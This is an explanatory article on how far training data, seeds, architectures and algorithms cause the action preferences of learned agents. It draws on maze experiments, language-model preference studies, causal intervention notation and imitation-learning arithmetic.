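# Whether training data causally determine the action preferences of learned agents

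## Agents, training data and action preferences

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Developers build a learned agent by using a learning algorithm to adjust a neural network to fit training data, rather than by writing rules for each choice. The resulting agent takes some actions more readily than others, and developers select training data largely in the hope of shaping these action preferences. It is harder than it looks to establish how far the data cause them.

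In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find one kind of object, such as a red cross, in small mazes that the agents saw as pictures. For an agent trained on red crosses, the rewarded object was always both red and a cross, so nothing in the data settles which property the agent should follow elsewhere. In a maze with a red ring and a black cross but no red cross, the agent may head for either object or wander until time runs out. Brown and Young found that this agent favoured cross shapes over red objects. The training data may have caused that preference, but so may the design of the network or the random numbers it started from.

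### How agents learn, and from what

An agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. For the maze agent, the situation is an image of 128 by 128 pixels, and the actions are moving up, down, left or right. The policy is a network that turns the image into a probability for each move, using 4.8 million adjustable numbers called weights. A rollout is one run through one maze, from the starting square until the agent reaches an object or 200 steps have passed. Researchers also call a single response from a language model during training a rollout.

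Chance affects the initial weights, the order in which the algorithm reads the data, the layout of each maze and the choice of each move from the policy's probabilities. A computer generates this randomness from a starting number called the seed. Two training runs with the same code, data and seed should in principle produce the same agent, but a different seed may produce a different agent.

In imitation learning, the agent learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. If the demonstrator went left at a junction, the algorithm raises the probability of going left at similar junctions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent acts without demonstrations and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The maze agents received +1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 on each step that did not reach it. An imitation learner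 can learn from a demonstrated action it would not have chosen itself, but a reinforcement learner is rewarded only for the action it took, so it has to explore to find out whether another would have earned more.

Language-model agents usually learn in both ways, in a sequence of stages called a training pipeline. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, in effect imitating whoever wrote it. In fine-tuning, developers use smaller, more targeted datasets. They train the model to imitate example responses, then apply RL with rewards based on people's judgements of its responses or on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting its output to something it can act on, so that the text it writes moves a piece on a grid or runs a command on a computer.

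Training data, in the broad sense, are everything that goes into the learning algorithm. They include demonstrations, text, reward labels (grades on particular actions or responses), and logs of situations, actions and rewards, whether from the agent itself or from another system. Less obviously, they include the situations in which the agent gathers experience. For example, the decision to put only a red cross in each maze is part of the red-cross agent's data, and it may be the most important part for explaining why the agent later goes to a black cross.

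A reinforcement learner produces much of its own training data. Brown and Young chose the mazes and the reward rule, but during each training stage of 3 million steps, the agent's own moves determined which squares it saw and which rewards it collected. An agent that happens to find a few objects early on while moving left will learn from those successes and move left more often. Its data are therefore partly an effect of preferences it has already formed. An imitator that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations has no such loop, so the causal question is much simpler in its case.

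### Measuring an action preference

An action preference is an agent's ranking of the actions open to it in a situation. Experimenters measure it by how often the agent chooses each action under controlled conditions, meaning that they switch learning off, hold the situation fixed or vary only features that should not matter, and run many rollouts with new random numbers. The definition does not imply that the agent wants or feels anything. Brown and Young ran 100 rollouts for each pair of objects, in mazes that contained both, with new walls and positions each time. They counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

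Researchers sometimes use two related quantities in place of such counts. One is the probability that the policy assigns to each action, which anyone with access to the network can read directly. The other is the estimated action value, the total future reward that the network predicts if the agent takes that action now. In the maze agents, one output (the actor) gives the move probabilities, and another (the critic) estimates future reward from the current position. A move's estimated value is the reward for that move plus the critic's estimate for the position it leads to.

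Nothing forces these quantities to agree. Take an invented fork in a corridor, with these readings for the two ways on:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimated with the critic | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Probability under the policy | 40% | 60% |
| Choices in ten rollouts | 6 | 4 |

The critic's reward estimate is slightly higher for left, but the policy favours right. Most of the ten rollouts went left by chance, since a policy with a 40% chance of going left will do so at least six times in ten rollouts about one time in six. In a hundred rollouts, a majority would go left less than 2% of the time. More rollouts will bring the counts closer to the policy's probabilities, but the counts won't come to reflect the critic's ranking however many are run, because the critic predicts reward and the agent does not act on that prediction directly.

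Even an agent that acts on its values may go against them while it is still learning. One standard rule adds a bonus of √(ln t / N) to the estimated value of each action, where t is the number of choices so far and N is the number of times the agent has tried that action. After 100 choices, an action with an estimated value of 0.6 and 90 trials gets a total of 0.83. An action with an estimated value of 0.5 and only 10 trials gets 1.18, so the agent takes it. The agent makes this choice to gain information, so the choice does not show that it prefers the second action.

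There is a common design in which values and probabilities always rank the actions alike. A softmax policy computes the probabilities from the values:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/τ)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, Q(s,a) is its estimated value, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the policy favors higher-valued actions. If two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.5, the better one has a probability of more than 99% at a temperature of 0.1, 73% at 0.5 and about 52% at 5, so it remains the more likely choice at all three temperatures.

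Economists reached the same formula by modelling how people choose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it for people who choose repeatedly over time, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the multinomial logit model that Daniel McFadden published in 1974. According to the survey, McFadden's choosers always pick the best option and look random only because the observer cannot see everything that influences them, whereas a reinforcement learner does randomise, because it does not yet know its environment. If a trained maze agent reaches the cross in 73 of 100 mazes, the count alone does not show whether its policy chooses at random with fixed odds or follows some feature the experimenter never listed, such as which object is nearer.

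### From pairwise choices to scores

With only two options the softmax formula shrinks to a simpler one. Give every option a score, and then

P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 50%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Chess's Elo rating uses the same model with a different unit.

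The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. If A wins with probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Under the model, the log-odds of A over B equal A's score minus B's. Suppose A beats B with log-odds 1, or about 73% of the time, and B beats C with log-odds 1 as well. A's score is then 2 above C's, so A must beat C with log-odds 2, or about 88% of the time. Adding the same number to every score would not change any prediction, so the researcher has to choose a zero point. Brown and Young assign zero to the outcome "reached neither object", so a positive score means that the agent tends to reach the object rather than run out of time.

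Brown and Young tested 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, and the model summarises the choices between them with 24 scores. But the model may not fit a given agent. If the agent in the example chose A over C only 60% of the time, no three scores could reproduce all three percentages. The scores could still put the options in the right order, but they couldn't match the strength of every preference. This might happen because colour drives the choice between A and B while shape drives the choice between A and C. An agent's choices may also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such an agent has no overall ranking, so anyone who claimed that some piece of training data had made it "prefer A" would have to say which option it preferred A to.

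Chance can also produce an apparent violation. With 100 rollouts per pair, the rate of choosing A over C would have to fall from the expected 88% to about 75% before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Brown and Young tested whether scores describe their agents by fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicting the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This is good evidence for a ranking of some kind, since nothing in training required one. However, predicting which object an agent chooses more often is easier than predicting how often it chooses it, and the predicted probabilities were off by about nine percentage points on average.

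### Preferring an action and preferring its outcome

If the agent that reached the black cross went left to get there, one maze is not enough to tell whether it prefers the cross or prefers going left. Swapping the two objects and leaving everything else in place separates these explanations. If the agent now goes right, it was following the cross, and if it still goes left, it was following a habit of movement. Brown and Young shuffled the positions in every maze, so their counts measure a preference between outcomes (which object the agent ends up at) and largely average out any leaning towards a particular move. With the layout held fixed, the same agent's choice between left and right is an action preference in the narrow sense.

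The two diverge further when the agent has wrong information or fails to use the information it has. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, separated these possibilities for gpt-oss-20b, a language model, as it navigated a text grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They estimated what the model's internal activity encoded about its position, and they inferred how much it valued each next position by inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the values that best explain observed choices. When the researchers used internal activity from the end of the model's written reasoning, the inferred values predicted 45.2% of its moves in situations left out of the fitting. When they used activity from before the reasoning, the figure was 29.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Part of the shortfall may come from the method,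 which looks only one step ahead. But Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model, when asked, correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway.

The measured preference also depends on when it is measured. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, forced a choice among the four moves, and recorded each move's probability. The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter, and the most probable move changed six times on average before it settled. For an agent that reasons before it acts, an action preference therefore means a preference at a stated point, normally when it acts.

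Training data could cause a change in an agent's action preferences without changing how it ranks outcomes. For example, new data might lead an agent to expect that the left corridor is a dead end. It would then turn right more often, but its ranking of the objects at the far ends would stay the same.

### What a language model states and what it does

A language model, unlike a maze agent, can also answer questions about its preferences. In terms borrowed from economics, its stated preference is what it endorses when asked in general terms, and its revealed preference is what its choices in particular cases imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, posed 23 general questions and matching concrete scenarios. One question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In the matching scenario, a nurse walked into a room and the model had to choose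 between "she" and "he". Gu and colleagues compared how often the model favoured each principle in the abstract with how often it followed that principle in context. The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1, and small changes of wording often flipped the choice.

Some of those pairs may not test consistency well. In one, the general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while in the scenario the model plays Peter and must say which of two women he likes. A model could describe people in general one way and choose differently for Peter without contradicting itself.

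*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) showed that the size of the gap also depends on how the question is asked. The researchers had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then through 3,000 written dilemmas, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When both parts forced a choice between two options, the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct was about 0.2. When the abstract part also allowed "equal preference" and "depends", which excluded weak comparisons, it rose to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they declined to take sides so often that little was left to rank. A forced choice can therefore make a model appear to have a preference when it has little or none. The same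 can happen in a maze with two objects, which is also a forced choice except that the agent can reach neither.

Even the "revealed" preferences in both of these studies are answers to written test items. A language model acts by writing, but picking option B in a story about reporting a fraud is a different act from sending the report. Evidence about what an agent does has to come from settings where its output changes something, as the moves did in Okcu and colleagues' grid.

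### Confounders and interventions

Suppose that in some town it rains on three days in ten, and people carry umbrellas on exactly those days. Cars crash on the main street on 20% of rainy days and 5% of dry ones. Someone who recorded only umbrellas and crashes would find that crashes were four times as likely on days when people carried umbrellas. Rain is a confounder here, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause (umbrellas) and the supposed effect (crashes), so that they vary together although neither causes the other.

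The town could test whether umbrellas cause crashes by tossing a coin each morning and ordering everyone to carry an umbrella on heads and leave it at home on tails. Crashes would then occur on 9.5% of both heads days and tails days, which is the average over rainy and dry days. Setting a variable in this way is called an intervention, and randomised medical trials rest on the same idea. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(crash | umbrellas) is the chance of a crash on days when people are seen carrying umbrellas, here 20%, while P(crash | do(umbrellas)) is the chance when people are made to carry them, here 9.5%. The do-operator replaces the rule that normally sets a variable ("people carry umbrellas when it rains") with a fixed value and leaves every other rule unchanged.

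Colour and shape always occurred together in the red-cross agent's training, so an observer cannot tell from a thousand successful runs to red crosses which of the two guides it. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) argues that observation alone generally cannot answer such questions about an agent, and illustrates this with a maze whose floor, grass or sand, indicated where the reward was. Testing the agent in a maze with a red ring and a black cross is an intervention, because the experimenter separates the two properties and observes which one the agent follows.

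That intervention changes the test situation and shows what the trained agent responds to, but not how it came to respond that way. Training has its own confounders. If two laboratories train on different data and get agents with different preferences, they probably also used different networks, algorithms and seeds, any of which could explain the difference. The seed can be a confounder even within a single laboratory. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so the red-cross agent's preference for crosses, considered on its own, could be an accident of its initial random weights.

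## What it means for training data to cause a preference

A claim that training data are responsible for a preference has to specify what happens to the seed, the network and the learning algorithm. One way to do this is to write training as a function:

policy = T(data, algorithm and architecture, starting weights, seed)

T stands for one complete run of the training code. The architecture is the network's layout, including how many layers it has and whether it has a memory. The algorithm includes settings such as the size of each weight update. If two policies differ, at least one of the inputs to T must in principle have differed.

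The formula includes the starting weights separately because of fine-tuning. When developers train a network from scratch, the seed generates the starting weights, which don't depend on any data. When developers fine-tune a language model, they start from weights that an earlier run of T produced from other data. Asking about the effect of the fine-tuning data means holding those weights fixed, while asking about the effect of all the data the model learned from means changing the earlier run too. The answers may differ, since fine-tuning data might do little to a preference that pretraining had already established.

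For a reinforcement learner, the data in this formula are what the developers supply, such as the mazes and the reward rule. The agent's own rollouts are also training data, but they happen inside T, and no one can set them without also changing how the agent learns.

### The data effect

Let m be a measured preference, for instance the share of rollouts in which an agent goes left at a fork. Let D be the original dataset, D′ an altered one, A the algorithm and architecture, w the starting weights and s the seed. Then

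data effect = mean over seeds of m(T(D′, A, w, s)) − mean over seeds of m(T(D, A, w, s))

An experimenter could instead run one seed on both datasets and compare the two agents. This would show how the same agent would have turned out with different data, which doctors can never find out about an individual patient and a drug. But the result may be fragile, because the seed determines how the algorithm shuffles the data. If D′ has one more example than D, the whole shuffle may change, and the two runs would then differ in the order of their examples as well as the content. Averaging over seeds keeps the result from depending on a single shuffle.

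Suppose an experimenter trains ten agents on each of two datasets, and nine prefer action L under the first dataset but only two do under the second. The data effect, measured as the difference in the share of agents that prefer L, is 0.7. If the choice of dataset made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 180 experiments. This is strong evidence of a large effect, but the data did not determine the preference, because one agent trained on the first dataset preferred the other action and two trained on the second preferred L. If the experimenter had used the same ten seeds for both datasets, switching from the first dataset to the second must have changed the preference from L to the other action for at least seven of them.

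Suppose that ten agents each choose L in half of their rollouts, and that after a change to the data, five always choose L and five always choose R. The mean share of L choices is 0.5 both times, so the data effect on that share is zero, even though all ten agents have changed. The new data made each agent choose the same action every time, and the seed determined which action. An experimenter who had trained only one agent on each dataset would have reported an effect of +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the seed.

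Measuring how far each agent's share of L choices was from an even split would have revealed the change. That distance rose from 0 to 0.5, so the data made the preferences much stronger without changing their average direction. Reporting the result for each seed, or at least the spread, is therefore safer than reporting the mean alone.

The number of seeds an experimenter needs depends on what is being measured. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares two properties of image classifiers. In earlier work by Picard, the accuracy of 50 classifiers that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Certified robustness, roughly the share of images for which small changes to the image provably won't alter the answer, had a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds, and the best and worst seeds were 83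 points apart. The two results come from different experiments, so the contrast isn't exact, but a one-point difference between two datasets would be convincing for accuracy and meaningless for certified robustness. An action preference may not be as stable across seeds as accuracy is.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) gives an example of a data effect that clearly exceeds the variation between seeds. It compares three ways of selecting pretraining text for a language model: a new filter, an older one and random choice. The experiment tested each method on two sources of text and at two scales, with three seeds per combination, for a total of 36 training runs from scratch. The selected texts did not change between seeds. The new filter gave the best average score on seven tasks in every combination and with every seed, and the standard deviation across seeds never exceeded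 0.66 percentage points. These scores measure skill rather than preference, and three seeds are few, though studies of behaviour rarely use even that many. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studies biases in language models' judgements, also fine-tunes with three seeds and notes that the cost of training large models makes such comparisons rare.

### Four strengths of claim

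Someone who claims that training data caused a preference may mean any of the following, from the weakest to the strongest:

- The data make some difference: there is a change to the data that would change the preference.
- A named feature of the data makes a specific difference: changing that feature in a stated way shifts the preference by a stated amount in a stated direction.
- The data suffice whatever the seed: with this algorithm and architecture, the data produce the preference in every run.
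- The data alone fix the preference, whatever the algorithm and architecture.

Almost any preference of a learned agent depends in some way on the training data, since replacing the data with random numbers would usually destroy the preference. Knowing this is of little use, because a developer cannot tell from it which data to change.

A claim about a named feature is more useful, but it needs a contrast. If someone says that the red crosses in Brown and Young's mazes caused an agent to prefer crosses, they need to specify what the agent would otherwise have trained on. The crosses could be replaced with red rings, crosses in many colours or no reward at all, and each replacement has its own data effect. Changing one feature and nothing else is also difficult. For example, deleting every demonstration of a left turn also makes the dataset smaller.

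Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model can succeed by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because both rules pick out the same "does". All the question examples in training were ambiguous in this way. In the test sentences, the two rules gave different results. For example, in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" but the main clause's is "does", and only the main-clause rule gives correct English.

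Qin and colleagues kept the question examples the same and changed a side task in which the model repeated a statement. In one dataset, every statement to be repeated had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn that doesn't sing. In another, such clauses came only at the end of the sentence, and a third dataset had no repetition task. They trained 50 models on each dataset, each with a different random seed. Every model answered the ambiguous questions perfectly. On the test sentences, models that had repeated inserted clauses strongly favoured the main-clause rule, while none of the models in the other two groups learned it. A specific feature of the data thus changed which word the models chose to move, and did so in a predictable direction, although these models aren't agents acting in a world.

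The result also comes close to showing that the data suffice whatever the seed, at least for the failure to learn the main-clause rule. All 50 seeds showed this failure, but if 6% of all seeds were exceptions, a sample of 50 would still include none about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, with ten seeds out of ten, exceptions could make up about a quarter of all seeds.

A dataset can also be sufficient for a preference without causing it. If a network's design made it turn left after any training, every seed trained on the dataset would prefer left, but so would every seed trained on any other dataset. A causal claim normally also requires that different data would have led to a different preference, setting aside cases where two parts of a dataset would each have been enough to produce it.

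The seed mattered much more with other datasets in the same study, so its influence depended on the composition of the data. Qin and colleagues mixed statements that favoured the main-clause rule with statements that favoured moving the first auxiliary. With some mixtures, such as when about 10% of the statements favoured the first auxiliary, test accuracy in many runs kept swinging during training and never settled. The runs that did settle clustered near 100% and 0%, so each had learned one of the two rules. Much as in the invented case of five agents that go left and five that go right, an average accuracy would describe none of the settled models.

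The claim that training data alone determine a preference is false if taken literally. An algorithm that made rewarded actions less likely could train on the same mazes and rewards as an ordinary algorithm and produce an agent that avoids the reward. To be defensible, the claim must be that the data determine the preference across a specified family of sensible algorithms and architectures.

### The argument that a model is its dataset

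James Betker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, made the best-known case for a claim of this strength. Betker had trained many generative models at OpenAI, and his short post reports what he noticed while varying their settings. The argument can be set out as three premises and two conclusions:

1. Trained models approximate their datasets very closely, including incidental patterns such as which photographs people tend to take.
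2. Given the same dataset, almost any model with enough weights and training time converges to the same point.
3. Very different image generators, for example, end up producing the same images.
4. Therefore the dataset determines a model's behaviour, and the architecture, the settings and the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) only affect how efficiently it gets there.
5. Therefore a name such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude" refers to a dataset rather than to a set of weights.

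*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) independently supports the premise about image generators. It compares diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, after training on the same collection of small images. The models used different kinds of network, training losses and procedures for generating an image, but they produced similar pictures when they started from the same noise. This was not an obvious outcome, because many different mappings from noise to pictures would reproduce the collection equally well.

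For language models, the most systematic evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025). The study used more than 6,000 snapshots of models in training to compare loss, a score for how poorly a model predicts text, on general text and on test questions. Changing the pretraining dataset substantially shifted the relation between the two losses. Changing the model size, most of the training settings tested, or the architecture, from Llama (a transformer) to Mamba (a quite different design), had little effect on it. These were real interventions, since the study retrained models from scratch, although it also used published models to fill gaps.

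Their direct comparisons give a sense of scale. The models below have about 420 million weights each and had seen about 8 billion fragments of text. The figures are average losses on five sets of test questions, as reported by Mayilvahanan and colleagues:

| Pretraining text | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted version) | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

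Moving from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowers the loss by 0.87 for Mamba and 0.74 for Llama, while the two architectures never differ by more than 0.16 on the same data. But the data do not always matter more than the architecture. The averages for The Pile and C4 are closer together than those for Mamba and Llama on FineWeb-Edu, although The Pile and C4 differ more on some individual tests.

Models with similar losses can have different preferences. Suppose one model gives action L a probability of 60%, another gives it 40%, and L is the right answer to half of the test questions. Both models then have an average loss of 0.71, but they prefer opposite actions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether the agreement they found extends to behaviour.

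The simplest objection to inferring behaviour from convergence is that the random seed also matters. In the grammar experiments, models with the same architecture, the same mixed data and perfect scores on ambiguous questions settled on opposite rules. Each had trained for 300,000 steps, and the runs that disagreed included ones that had become stable, so a defender of Betker's argument cannot easily attribute the disagreement to too little training. A better reply is that models trained from different seeds tend to be similar at a large scale. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes four small language models, trained from different seeds, whose internal organisation developed in strikingly similar ways. It also found smaller differences and did not establish their cause. Similar internal organisation is weak evidence about preferences, since a preference between two actions could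 depend on one of these smaller differences.

The defender can also make the weaker claim that data determine behaviour in situations like those in the data. This fits both the image generators and the grammar models, but it leaves out the most interesting cases. Developers can directly observe what an agent does in the mazes it trained on. What caused its preference becomes important when it encounters a red ring and a black cross, and the premise about approximating the dataset does not cover that case.

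The evidence for the objection from architecture is mixed. According to Qin and colleagues, earlier studies found that tree-structured networks consistently learned the main-clause rule, while transformers seemed biased towards the simpler one. Later work found that transformers could also learn the main-clause rule if training continued long after their scores on familiar sentences had stopped improving. This supports Betker, whose claim assumes enough training time. But another study found that transformers learned the rule only when their training objective was to predict text. The objective is part of the algorithm, so something other than the data made a difference.

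A maze experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows that architecture can affect an agent's actions. The agent saw a cue at the start of a wide corridor and had to turn left or right at the far end according to the cue. The researchers compared a network that had an internal memory with one that had none, and describe no other difference between the two. Both turned the correct way in at least 97% of rollouts. Then the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along. The agent with a memory still turned the correct way in 99.6% of rollouts. The agent without one did so in only 10.7% after one cue and 0.4% after the other, because it had been using its position near a wall as a reminder of the cue. Betker could fairly answer that a network without a memory is not the kind of model he had in mind. But then the family of architectures has to be restricted by more than size and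 success in training, since this network succeeded in training.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because the learner generates part of its own dataset. Suppose that two agents start in the same maze with different seeds, and early luck gives one mostly experience of going left and the other mostly experience of going right. If "the dataset" means the maze and the reward rule, both agents had the same dataset but came to prefer different actions. A defender of Betker's conclusion could count the recorded experience as part of the dataset, so that the datasets differ too. But that experience is an effect of the seed, the algorithm and the architecture. The dataset would then be only an intermediate cause of the preference, which is much less than Betker concluded. A separate experiment could train a new agent on another agent's recorded experience to measure how much that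 experience contributes to the preference by itself.

The conclusion about names would not follow even if everything before it were true. A recipe may determine exactly how a cake turns out, but the word "cake" still refers to the cake and not to the recipe. Betker's observations are good evidence that data have large effects and that many engineering choices have smaller effects than people commonly think. They support claims about how well-trained models behave on familiar material, but they do not show that data alone determine a preference in an unfamiliar situation.

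### The grass and sand maze

Testing what a trained agent responds to takes much less computation than retraining it, but it does not establish whether the training data caused the agent's preference. The grass and sand maze of Déletang and colleagues illustrates the difference. The maze was T-shaped, with a reward pill at the end of the left or right corridor. The researchers trained agent A only on mazes where the floor type indicated the pill's side, so it met two of the four possible combinations of floor type and side. They trained agent B on all four.

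In mazes like those agent A had trained on, the two agents acted alike. When the pill was on the left, each went left with probability 0.996, estimated from 1,000 rollouts. The researchers then placed the pill at random, regardless of the floor type. With the pill on the left, agent B still went left with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability only 0.536. Agent A was following the floor type, which now matched the pill's side only about half the time. When the researchers set the floor type instead, agent A went to the side it indicated with probability about 0.99, while agent B did so about half the time.

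The training function separates this finding from a finding about data. An agent's choice comes about in two steps:

policy = T(data, algorithm and architecture, starting weights, seed)

choice = policy(situation)

Moving the pill changes the situation but not the policy, so it shows what a choice depends on, which for agent A is the floor type. To find out why the choice depends on that, an experimenter has to change something in the upper line and train again. Thousands more rollouts with the pill in different places would make the estimate for agent A more precise, but they would not show whether its training mazes, architecture or seed made it follow the floor.

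Déletang and colleagues did in effect change the data as well, because agents A and B trained on different mazes. They describe the same network design and algorithm for their agents in general, so the training mazes are the natural explanation for the difference. But they describe only one agent of each kind and did not estimate how much the results might vary. On this evidence alone, agent A might have followed the floor because of an unlucky random seed.

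Two further comparisons in the same work make bad luck a less plausible explanation. In one, an agent trained with the reward placed anywhere in a room collected it about 98.5% of the time in every quarter of the room. An agent trained with the reward only in the southern quarter collected it 98.6% of the time there, but only 23.0% of the time in the northern quarter. In the other, the reward was behind a door that might need a key. An agent trained only with closed doors picked up the key in 99.6% of rollouts where the door was open and the key was useless. An agent trained with both open and closed doors picked it up in 51.3% of such rollouts.

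Fetching the key comes closest to an action preference in the narrow sense, because the agent had a reason to fetch it in training but not in the test. In all three pairs, the agent with the narrower data acted as one would predict from what its data lacked. The seed could explain these results only if it produced the predicted difference each time. The results therefore support a causal claim about a specific feature of the data, but they don't show what proportion of agents would turn out the same way.

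The two kinds of intervention work best together. Moving the pill revealed that agent A was following the floor, which suggested which feature of the training data to suspect. An experimenter could then train many agents on two combinations of floor and pill, train many others on all four, and test each agent by moving the pill. The difference between the two groups would be the data effect on following the floor.

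### Agents as systems that would have adapted

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

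Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the cheese is usually on the left instead, with the same probability of 0.9. Once the mouse has learned this from repeated trials, it will choose left. It will also switch to left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four. The mouse counts as an agent because its policy responds to changes in what its choices lead to.

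The effect of moving the cheese depends on when the experimenter moves it. If the experimenter moves it in a single trial, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse cannot adapt and goes right as before. If the experimenter moves it in every trial from the start, the mouse learns a different policy. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on its policy from those made after. For a trained agent, the first kind changes the training data and the second changes the test situation.

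Most policies learned by reinforcement are frozen after training. A frozen policy would act as before if someone rewired its maze so that "left" moved it right, just as a thermostat would if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a policy is in general not an agent by their definition. The policy together with its training process is an agent, because training in the rewired maze would have produced a different policy.

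For such a system, the weakest of the four claims is true by definition. It counts as an agent in this sense only if some change in what its actions lead to during training would have changed its policy. We therefore learn nothing new about a particular reinforcement learner from the fact that data make some difference to its choices. The interesting questions are which features of the data matter and by how much.

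Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding causes resembles the definition of a data effect. To test whether one variable causes another, they vary the first, hold all other variables fixed, and check whether the probability distribution of the second changes. Unlike the definition of a data effect, their test compares whole distributions rather than means, so it would detect the change in the ten agents that went from undecided to decisive, even though the average stayed at 0.5.

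Their account does not support the stronger claims about data, because it assumes away much of what makes those claims doubtful. Its proofs require agents always to choose what is best for them and to break ties between equally good policies in a fixed order. Under these assumptions, the seed cannot affect which policy an agent learns. Real training does not guarantee this. The red-cross agent earned exactly the same reward in training for going to red objects as for going to crosses, and nothing in the training mazes ensures that agents trained with different seeds break the tie in the same way.

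Kenton and colleagues also show that data can carry an influence that a diagram of the finished system leaves out. They consider a recommender system that selects content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. If designers fitted that model to records of past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would have changed the records, and therefore the model and the policy. If the designers had instead derived the predictions without relying on such records, the change would not have affected the policy in this way. Two systems could therefore run in the same way today even though only one system's preferences depended on how people had reacted in the past.

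The definition treats imitation differently from reinforcement, so it is an uncertain guide to whether data cause preferences in general. A network might learn from a fixed set of recordings of someone walking through a maze. If an experimenter changes the maze but keeps the recordings, training will produce the same policy as before. The reasoning that Kenton and colleagues apply to thermostats implies that the network and its training process are an agent only if the person in the recordings is included, because that person would have walked differently in the changed maze. Yet replacing the recordings could change almost every choice the network makes.

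## How demonstrations shape an imitating agent's choices

If an imitator learns from a fixed set of recordings, we can use simple arithmetic to predict the preference it will learn for any situation the recordings cover well.

### Copying the demonstrator's frequencies

Imitators that output probabilities usually learn by minimising a loss that Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, write as

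loss = −Σ log π(a|s)

where the sum runs over every recorded situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. A recorded action adds a lot to the loss if the policy gives it a low probability, and little if the policy gives it a high one.

Say a demonstrator comes to the same junction ten times and goes left seven times and right three times. If the policy goes left with probability p, these ten records contribute

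L(p) = −7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this function is −7/p + 3/(1 − p), which is zero when 7(1 − p) = 3p, so p = 0.7. The loss there is 6.11, compared with 6.93 at p = 0.5 and 7.65 at p = 0.9, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The imitator therefore minimises its loss by matching the demonstrator's frequencies, going left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. The same reasoning works for any number of actions.

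If an experimenter deletes five of the seven left turns, two lefts and three rights remain, so p falls to 0.4 and the agent now prefers right. This calculation uses neither the architecture nor the seed, but it assumes that the network can set its probabilities at this junction without changing those elsewhere, and that training reaches the minimum loss.

An imitator that copies how often each action appears in its training data may not match any demonstrator's preference. If seven drivers who always go left and three who always go right each provide one demonstration, the imitator will go left about 70% of the time, which none of the drivers does. An imitator that outputs a single steering angle and minimises squared error learns the average instead. If left is −1 and right is +1, it will steer at −0.4, which nobody demonstrated. Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which generate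 movements from random noise and can represent both turns without averaging them.

### Where the demonstrations run out

The loss has no term for a situation that nobody demonstrated. The policy still gives each action a probability there, but those probabilities come from weights that training adjusted for other situations, so the architecture, the algorithm and the random seed have more influence.

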